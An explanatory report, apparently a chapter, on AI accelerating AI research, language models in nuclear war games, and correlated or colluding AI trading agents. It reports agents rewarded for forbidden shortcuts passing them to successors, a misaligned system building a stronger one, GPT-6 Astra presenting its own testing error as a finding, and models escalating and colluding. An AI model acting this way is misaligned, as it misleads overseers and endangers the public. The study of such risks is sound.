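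Faults can pass from one model to the next. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for taking forbidden shortcuts. If a model that had learned to take them wrote the tasks or scored the answers for its successor's training, the successor could learn to do the same. People would be less likely to notice, because they would check a smaller share of the work. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes the scenario that researchers fear most, in which a misaligned system helps build a much stronger one before anyone understands it, and people lose their chance to contain it.

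Companies could use the same models to speed up safety research, which would make faster progress less dangerous if safety kept pace. Some signs suggest it might not. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain goes to safety.

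A company can choose to slow the loop, but it gives up its lead if it slows down alone. For this reason, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, he addressed the whole industry.

### When each doubling comes sooner

Better models add research labour, but improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. We can compare these effects using r, the number of times capability doubles when cumulative research input doubles. We assume that research labour is proportional to capability, so a model that is twice as capable does twice as much research in a month.

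To double capability, total input has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Twice as much labour is also available, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before. The table uses 12 months for the first doubling, which is an illustrative assumption.

| r | Time for each doubling, relative to the one before | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
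|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | The same | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

With r = 2, the intervals shrink so quickly that all the doublings, including the first, would take about 41 months in total, or 3.4 times the first interval. Capability can't become infinite, so r would have to fall at some point, but a great deal could happen before then. With r = 1, each doubling takes the same amount of time. With r = 0.5, capability rises by the same amount each year, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

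The largest omission is computing power. Researchers have to test their ideas, and writing code faster doesn't shorten a long training run. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, cites a formula by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If computing power stays fixed, doubling labour speeds up research by a factor of only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Each doubling of capability then takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the one before.

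| r | With computing power growing in step with labour | With fixed computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 0.97 times |
| 1 | The same | 1.37 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2.73 times |

The explosive case is now very unlikely, because progress speeds up only if r exceeds about 1.8, rather than 1. In reality, computing power is growing. Kwa estimates that it triples each year, which by this formula makes research about 1.6 times faster each year even with no extra labour. But companies have to build data centres and buy chips to add computing power, which takes longer than copying a model.

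The calculation also treats capability as one quantity and r as a constant, and it leaves out human researchers, who still supply much of the judgement. It is much more useful for seeing what people disagree about than for predicting a date.

### Twice the pace at Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence from inside a laboratory comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

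The main published measurement uses an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look larger than it was.

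METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that researchers also need computing power for experiments. A company has a strong reason to buy more computing power when its researchers suddenly have more ideas to test. Tadepalli calculates that counting the increase in computing power for experiments brings AI's share below 50%. The objection matters for policy because governments can measure and restrict computing power more easily than they can restrict ideas.

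Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, since publishing the methods could speed up the whole industry if they work as well as METR suggests. But the redactions leave the public relying on the judgement of a few people.

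Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, measured against the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. In a public report in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below two in an unpublished version of that report and called a higher figure plausible. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

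### From one researcher's speed to the company's

Estimates of AI's effect on the speed of research range from a slowdown to a twelvefold speedup, largely because they measure different things. In a 2025 METR trial, AI made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2.

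| Source | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 trial | Developers' speed on coding tasks | About 20% slower |
| METR's 2026 survey | Value of respondents' own work, by their own account | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Kwa, July 2026 | Output of an Anthropic researcher | About 2.5 times |
| Informal staff polls at Anthropic, October 2026 | Speed at one's own work | About 12 times |
| METR's assessment, October 2026 | Rate at which Anthropic's models improve | About 2 times |

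The polls deserve the least weight because staff voted with emoji reactions in a chat program, and the 2025 trial shows how wrong such impressions can be. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

Kwa started from code output, which is easier to count. Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives 8^0.5, or 2.83 times the research output. Kwa lowered this to about 2.5 because AI probably speeds up routine code more than important code. Some of the extra code may also be padding. In the 2025 trial, ten developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for padding at that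 rate would lower the estimate to about two.

Under Greenblatt's formula, if researchers get 2.83 times as much done, the company's research moves only 1.77 times as fast (2.83^0.55), because the computing power for experiments has not changed. To double the pace, researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result and gets a much larger number. Capability depends on better methods and the computing power used in training. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding methods takes labour and experiments in roughly equal measure, so labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra then allows for the easy ideas Anthropic has already used up, and estimates that labour has to rise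 about tenfold.

The gap between 3.5 and ten comes mainly from those two extra steps. Cotra's figure is close to the 12 in the staff polls, but both numbers are so uncertain that their agreement is weak support. If Tadepalli is right about the added computing power, labour would have had to rise much less.

### Long tasks and poor judgement

Tests of public models give a mixed picture of how much more of the work AI could take over. METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put this length at up to 27 hours for the best public models and found that it doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) had put the doubling time at about 210 days historically and 135 days for that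 year in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since then. If the trend held, by the autumn of 2027 models would be completing half of the tasks that take a skilled person a month.

Most of these tasks have answers that a computer can check, and companies train models heavily on such tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, found faster progress on three of four measures, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics. The models do worse on work that is harder to check. When METR had them score philosophical arguments, for instance, they performed worse than people.

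Epoch AI also tests models on its own employees' work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard for employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

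*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from the previous round in which GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer, and GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A careful human reader could catch this mistake, but in a laboratory where models also read the reports, it might shape the next round of training.

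A model that scores 65% on a job may be further from automating it than the score suggests, because the remaining faults may be the hardest to fix and somebody has to find them. Work that gets a failing grade can still be useful. Epoch AI removed the task of making basic charts because a model could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The leaders' best average was 65% in October, so 82% in November suggests quick improvement, though the two rounds may not be exactly comparable.

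How much weak judgement slows the loop depends on what can replace that judgement. If choosing experiments and interpreting results takes a fifth of a researcher's time and AI does not help with it, the researcher can become at most five times as fast, which would rule out both Cotra's ten and the polls' 12. But a researcher who can run ten experiments in the time one used to take has less need to pick the right one first. Kwa's data offer some support for this. If extra code were useless without an equal increase in everything else, Anthropic's researchers could at most have doubled their code output, but they increased it eightfold. However, a lot of that code may not have been useful.

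### Whether the loop will speed up

METR's result is not enough to determine r, because Anthropic could have doubled its pace with either a large increase in labour and a low r or a smaller increase and a high r. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore looks at each stage of the loop separately and concludes that it "could go either way", but does not give a number for r.

Davidson finds the strongest evidence at the first stage, where better models supply more research labour. Computing power could become the bottleneck at the second stage, where more labour leads to more research. Davidson argues that Anthropic's doubled pace already refutes the view that extra labour achieves little unless computing power speeds up too, but accepts that a shortage of computing power could still slow research later. This argument depends on only labour having sped up. Two weeks later,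 Tadepalli weakened it by objecting that Anthropic may have avoided the bottleneck by buying more computing power for experiments. At the last stage, where more research leads to better models, Davidson sees only a slight change in the evidence.

Others expect more. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, sees no clear bottleneck. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted METR's details on bottlenecks, so readers cannot judge how hard the investigators looked or what they would have counted as a bottleneck. But Cotra also points out that faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so AI has to add more and more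 labour just to keep the pace doubled.

Forecasts have been too low so far. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That is a reason to take a further rise seriously, but a single year of faster progress looks much the same whether AI research is continuing to accelerate or has moved once to a faster, steady pace. Even without any compounding, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, and doubts that society could cope with that.

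Data from the next year or two should help to distinguish the two cases. If r is high enough, the rate will keep rising even without faster growth in computing power. Outsiders may struggle to see this acceleration because it is much less clear in released models alone. Mowshowitz observes that a single jump in the spring of 2026 fits the released models about as well as acceleration does, but that the unreleased models make this explanation hard to sustain.

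## Nuclear escalation: language models in simulated crises

Nuclear weapons can already kill many millions of people, so AI could contribute to a catastrophe of that size just by making leaders more likely to use them. Nobody can test this in a real crisis, so researchers have placed language models in simulated ones.

### Twenty-one games

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a professor at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, for a total of 21 games.

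Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice in advance. Each had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional attacks to a nuclear strike on the enemy's capital and cities. To imitate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level move with a more extreme one.

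In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets. A news item from King's College London says this figure refers to threats, but in Payne's paper it refers to actual use. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. Gemini chose one, and two more happened when simulated accidents escalated lesser moves by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level moves.

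Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 the most. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game, up from 17% without one, and won 75% of its matches against other models, up from none. Claude's wins fell from every match to a third of them when there was a deadline.

Two war-game studies from 2024, by Rivera and colleagues and by Lamparth and colleagues, found that older language models tended to escalate, in rare cases to using nuclear weapons, and could be more aggressive than human experts.

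### One model, three rates of nuclear use

One objection is that the prompts and rules produced these results. Payne's scoring gave territory to the side that took the more extreme action, and a side won outright by gaining enough territory, so conceding usually meant losing it. Threats against cities also counted for much less until someone had used a nuclear weapon. The models did not see the point values, but they could see territory change hands. In one scenario, the models were told that success "requires decisive nuclear action".

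The deadline result has a similar weakness. Some scenarios with deadlines also threatened the player with annihilation or the overthrow of its government, and Payne accepts that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the story.

Two other studies tested GPT-5.2 in different situations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about what a real nuclear-armed state should do in a crisis. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) described a board game in which only the model's side had nuclear weapons and a launch guaranteed victory.

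| Study | Situation | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Long game against a nuclear-armed rival | 64% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One question, no instruction to win | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | One move, no possible retaliation, instructions to win | 93% to 100% of runs |

Part of the gap between the first two rows exists because one gives a share of games and the other a share of answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both players. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, at least one side would use nuclear weapons in about 47% of games (1 − 0.98^31). That is about half of Payne's 95%, so the rules, the stories and the models' reactions to each other probably account for much of the remaining gap.

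Small changes in the question can also change the models' answers. In one of Touchent's scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs but only 17% of Japanese ones. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the states' real policies.

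The objection therefore refutes any claim that a model has a fixed tendency to use nuclear weapons. But the results are still relevant to real use, because an officer consulting a model in a crisis may well mention a deadline and a threat to the nation's survival in the question too.

Models may also treat a game as fiction. Touchent found that several models refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike but took part when the same decision was a move in a game. Games are therefore weak evidence of what a model would advise if it treated the crisis as real. But armed forces also use war games to prepare plans, and a model that refuses to help with a plan when asked directly might help if the user calls it an exercise.

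Such games can show that a model that seems restrained under some conditions may not be under others, but they cannot be used to estimate the probability of nuclear war. Payne's sample is small, and Jensen and colleagues have no human experts' answers to compare with the models'.

### Who can order a launch

The most direct objection is that no government is known to let a language model decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and Payne says no one proposes it. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use them.

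Those promises may not last. The Soviet Union built a system, often called the "dead hand", to help order retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites it as a precedent and suggests that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states whose position is worsening.

Even if every state keeps its promise, AI can affect decisions that people make. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, where participants noted that parts of nuclear command and communication systems already include AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that escalation could result from automated systems, human decisions, incomplete information and pressure to respond, without any AI deciding to start a war.

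### Less time to decide

The US armed forces want AI to speed up decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a Pentagon strategy for using AI to analyse information from every kind of battlefield. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to connect nuclear command and communications to the same network.

Conventional forces already work this way. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reports that in the war against Iran, US commanders used the AI-supported Maven Smart System to get targeting information in minutes instead of hours or days. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a September hearing in Washington about the danger that human checks will not keep up.

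Faster analysis can give leaders more time to decide when the deadline is fixed. A long-range missile takes roughly 30 minutes to arrive, so if AI cuts the analysis from ten minutes to four, leaders gain six minutes. But leaders have less time when AI also speeds up the threat. Suppose AI cuts the time a country needs to plan a conventional attack on its rival's missile bases from 48 hours to six hours. The rival then has 42 fewer hours to negotiate, and perhaps even less time if automated systems on both sides react to each other.

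According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks*, automated command systems might make decisions more careful but also make escalation faster. One panellist at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting argued that delay can calm a crisis by giving diplomats time to talk.

People may also treat advice differently when they are rushed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of medical image analysis, found that time pressure increased the weight people gave to an AI's suggestions, but did not make them follow wrong AI advice more often.

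### Officers who trust the machine

Automation bias is excessive reliance on automated advice. Kahn and colleagues tested for it in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had up to ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could change their answer.

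On the easier images, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate the chance of following wrong advice, which was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

The study also counted correct AI advice as rejected in about 45% of trials in both groups. This figure probably overstates distrust, because it covers everyone who kept their first answer and, judging by the number of trials, some of them already agreed with the advice.

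The results are mildly reassuring about young American officers, though the study cannot show that their training was the reason. Identifying an aircraft in an experiment is also very different from advising a president. The researchers did not test what happens when a system fails to give a warning. They also cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. Operators might therefore be checking a military system least closely when it fails after years of good performance.

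Trusting an automated system too little can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

### False alarms

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles than the system showed. US warning systems now use partly automated tools to detect and track possible launches. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that AI could improve how these systems process, verify and present information.

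Even a very good warning system would produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the daily chance of an attack is one in a million and the daily chance of a false alarm is one in 10,000. After an alarm, the chance that the attack is real is about 1%. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, that chance would still be only about 9%.

That improvement would make a mistaken launch less likely unless people also became more than ten times as likely to act on a false alarm. The research on consistently accurate systems gives some reason to worry about this, but nobody has measured the effect among officers who handle nuclear warnings.

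The United States also compares two kinds of sensor: satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missile. If each is wrong once in 1,000 cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong once in a million cases. An AI program that merged the two sources could make one mistake that affected both, and the officer would lose the independent check. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting saw a risk of accidental error in using AI to combine warning data, but thought AI could also improve intelligence analysis.

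### Finding hidden weapons

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI could make it much easier to locate warheads, missiles and submarines, and therefore more feasible to strike first with less fear of retaliation.

The attacker would need nearly perfect information, because a single surviving submarine could destroy many cities. If a country had ten submarines at sea and its rival had an independent 90% chance of locating each, the rival would locate all ten only 35% of the time. With a 99% chance for each, it would locate all ten about 90% of the time.

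A government could not be sure how well its rival could track its weapons. It might fear losing them and put them on higher alert or fire first, long before the rival's tracking was good enough to threaten them.

There is no public evidence that any state can track all of a major rival's hidden nuclear forces. Maven uses computer vision to identify targets, but finding a submarine in the open ocean is much harder. Evidence is also lacking on how leaders would treat such tracking data. Kahn and colleagues left their hardest images out of the automation-bias measure because participants could not check the advice themselves. A leader looking at a map of probable submarine positions would also be unable to check it.

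### What Trump and Xi agreed

On 20 November 2026, after President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026).

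Neither side put the agreement that Bessent described into a written statement after the talks, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither has explained how the agreement would work. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment, affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included it in its published account of their meeting.

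The 2026 wording covers far more than nuclear launches, but an officer who approves a machine's list of targets after a few seconds also counts as "involved". A leader with full authority over a launch may still have too little time, receive a false warning or be mistaken about the enemy's submarines. AI may also have drafted the options the leader is choosing from. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, models recommended a nuclear threat in 8% to 22% of their answers on escalation, depending on the model.

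Petrov had the final say over what to report, and he also had an independent reason to doubt the machine. A rule to protect this kind of doubt might require evidence that no AI system had processed, or a minimum time for human review. The two governments would struggle to verify such a rule, because the satellites they can use to count missile silos cannot show what software a command centre runs.

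## Financial crashes: trading systems that act alike

In many financial markets, programs send orders within thousandths of a second, without a person approving each one. This kind of trading can start a crash even if every program works correctly and nobody intends harm. This is a systemic risk, meaning harm that comes from widespread use or from interactions among many systems, with no single culprit. The best-studied case is the brief plunge in US share prices on 6 May 2010, known as the "flash crash".

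### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

Worries about Greek government debt had already pushed prices down that day, and buyers were getting scarce. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. It wanted to protect itself against a further fall in the shares it owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the sale took about 20 minutes, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. US regulators later found that the firm had set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

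Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms that use programs to buy and sell within fractions of a second and try to hold very little at any time. They soon held more than they wanted and began selling, often to one another. This raised trading volume even though few new buyers had arrived, so the first firm's program, which took account only of volume, sold faster.

The futures fell about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Traders who profit from gaps between related prices bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders passed the same contracts back and forth while the price dropped. They traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

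At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange, CME, halted trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. Many individual shares were still falling, because automated trading systems had withdrawn, as their owners had planned, when prices moved too far. Some orders were then filled at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use, and shares in a few well-known companies sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The Dow Jones index, which had dropped nearly 1,000 points, closed 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

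CME Group (2010) objected that the large sale was a legitimate hedge, that it made up only 1.3% of the day's volume in these contracts, and that the exchange's controls had worked as designed. This makes the episode more worrying, because it suggests that an order of fairly ordinary size can tip an unsettled market into a crash. One trader, Navinder Sarao in London, did act in bad faith. He placed large orders that day that he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation in 2016. But the programs that drove the steepest part of the fall were working as their owners intended.

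### Why a thousand systems may count as three

The trading programs of 2010 acted alike mainly because they had similar limits on how much to hold and when to stop. If many firms rely on the same few AI models, their programs may also evaluate trades in the same way. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 about traders using a small group of models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

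Suppose 1,000 analysts each misread a company's accounts slightly. Some will overvalue the company and others will undervalue it, so most of the errors cancel out. But if 1,000 trading programs consult the same model, they may all make the same mistake. Even if the model is right, the programs would all place orders in the same direction at the same moment, before a person could find out what was happening.

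A standard formula shows how much shared errors matter. Let each of n systems make an error that is zero on average and has variance σ² (the average of the squared error). Let ρ be the correlation between any two systems' errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average error contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) shared terms of ρσ², all divided by n²:

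[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] ÷ n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Adding systems shrinks the second term but leaves the first one, ρ, untouched.

| Number of systems | Variance if ρ = 0 | Variance if ρ = 0.3 | Number of independent systems that would do as well as those with ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1σ² | 0.37σ² | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.001σ² | 0.301σ² | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001σ² | 0.300σ² | 3.3 |

If each system's estimate of a share's value has a typical error (standard deviation) of 10%, the average of 1,000 independent estimates has a typical error of about 0.3%. If the systems' errors have a correlation of 0.3, that rises to about 5.5%. A market whose prices depend on such systems could look diverse because they have a thousand separate owners, yet misprice shares about as badly as if three or four independent traders set the price.

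Measured correlations may be higher still. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. By the formula above, that implies a correlation of about 0.68, at which even a million forecasters would be equivalent to only about 1.5. Better models may not reduce the correlation. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated markets, leading language models tended to fail together at correcting wrong prices, and that this correlation grew with the models' capability.

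The formula leaves out traders who use other methods and can profit by betting against a shared mistake. These traders limit the damage if they have enough money and recognise the mistake in time. The formula also uses a fixed correlation, but systems that behave differently on ordinary days may all reach their loss limits in a crisis and sell together.

### Copying the crowd or reading alike

Some evidence suggests that AI traders would make markets calmer. Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a classic herding experiment with language models in place of financial professionals. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), the models followed their private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Cascades, in which traders follow the crowd against their own information, made up 0–9% of the models' decisions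 and about 20% of the professionals'.

Other studies suggest the opposite. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, describes an experiment in which models copied analysts' ratings from their instructions. In a simulated market, agents with similar prompts traded in similar ways. Another simulation, with up to 1,000 AI investors, produced bubbles as optimistic beliefs spread among the agents.

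These results are easier to reconcile if copying and correlation are separate problems. Participants in Hansen and Lee's experiment each had their own private information, so relying on it kept their decisions varied. Two real trading programs that read the same news with the same model have nearly the same information, so they could ignore each other and still sell at the same moment. The experiment is therefore good evidence against copying as a cause of panic, but it provides little evidence about shared errors.

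Economists already have ways to measure whether investors crowd into the same trades. Applying them to live trading by AI agents could settle how much this matters, but the survey found no study that had done so.

### Collusion that nobody programmed

Trading programs may also learn to cooperate at other people's expense. Calvano and colleagues (2020) let two learning programs set prices for competing products. The programs were not told to cooperate and could not communicate, yet they learned to charge more than competing sellers would. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) recounts that when one program cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own, and both later returned to the high price.

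An invented example shows why high prices can last. Suppose two sellers each earn $15 a day if both charge high prices and $10 if both charge competitive ones. If one undercuts the other, it earns $20 that day, but its rival then keeps prices low for three days. The undercutting seller earns $50 over the four days ($20 + $10 + $10 + $10), when it would have earned $60 by keeping its price high. A program can learn by trial and error that undercutting earns less, without any concept of an agreement.

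Programs that act more often can learn to collude sooner. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) found that a newer kind of learning program could reach high prices within 50,000 rounds. That would take about 137 years at one round a day, but about 14 hours at one round a second. In 36% of the simulations, the programs had learned punishments that made a one-round price cut unprofitable. In the rest, at least some price cuts would still have been profitable, so the high prices were less secure.

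Language models may not need this training. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses experiments by Fish and colleagues, who tested whether language models, which are already trained on broad data, would collude. The models reached high prices on their own.

Dou and colleagues (2025) studied the question in financial markets, as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains. They simulated trading programs that knew something about an asset's true value. Competing traders would normally act on such knowledge until the price reflected it and the profit disappeared. These programs instead learned to react to it too weakly, which kept their profits high. Sometimes the threat of punishment sustained this behaviour. In other cases the programs shared the same flaw in how they learned, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity". This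 flaw can persist even in efficient markets, and rules against secret agreements would be hard to apply to it because there is no agreement.

Collusion of this kind usually works as a hidden charge on other investors, which is far from a catastrophe. It matters for crashes because it also makes the market less liquid, so a sale of a given size moves the price further. Itay Goldstein and Winston Wei Dou of the Wharton School see a more direct danger. Their research suggests that well-informed AI traders could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026).

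Most of the pricing experiments involve only two firms, whereas a stock market has thousands of participants. Both theory and laboratory experiments with people suggest that collusion gets harder as more firms take part. However, *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) notes that adding agents does not necessarily bring prices down to the competitive level. The learning method also matters. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) argues that programs cannot collude if they learn to avoid any option that is always worse than another, so regulators might one day favour such designs.

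### What central banks see

Central banks have warned about these dangers more often than they have observed them. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and reduce the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

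No known crash prompted the change in tone. In June, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change* that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to simulate markets of AI agents and find out which design features cause herding. If the results are reliable, regulators could act on them before such agents control much money.

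Financial institutions that use the same AI supplier could face shared risks even when they use the technology for different tasks, according to European Central Bank (ECB) research summarised in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). A faulty update might disrupt lending at one bank and investment decisions at another on the same morning. Reliance on a few encryption standards creates a similar dependence, although a supplier can withdraw an update much faster than the world can replace its encryption.

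Supervisors normally check firms one at a time, which works poorly when the risk comes from many firms' systems acting alike. Lincoln Booth, a student at the University of Oxford, argues that UK and EU law already covers much of the relevant conduct, including some market interactions that a firm could foresee. But he concludes that the law does not clearly cover a crowd that emerges when separate, lawful systems act alike (Legal Theory Blog, *Booth on the Algorithmic Crowd*, 2026). A firm cannot see its rivals' models, so it may have no way of knowing that it is part of such a crowd.

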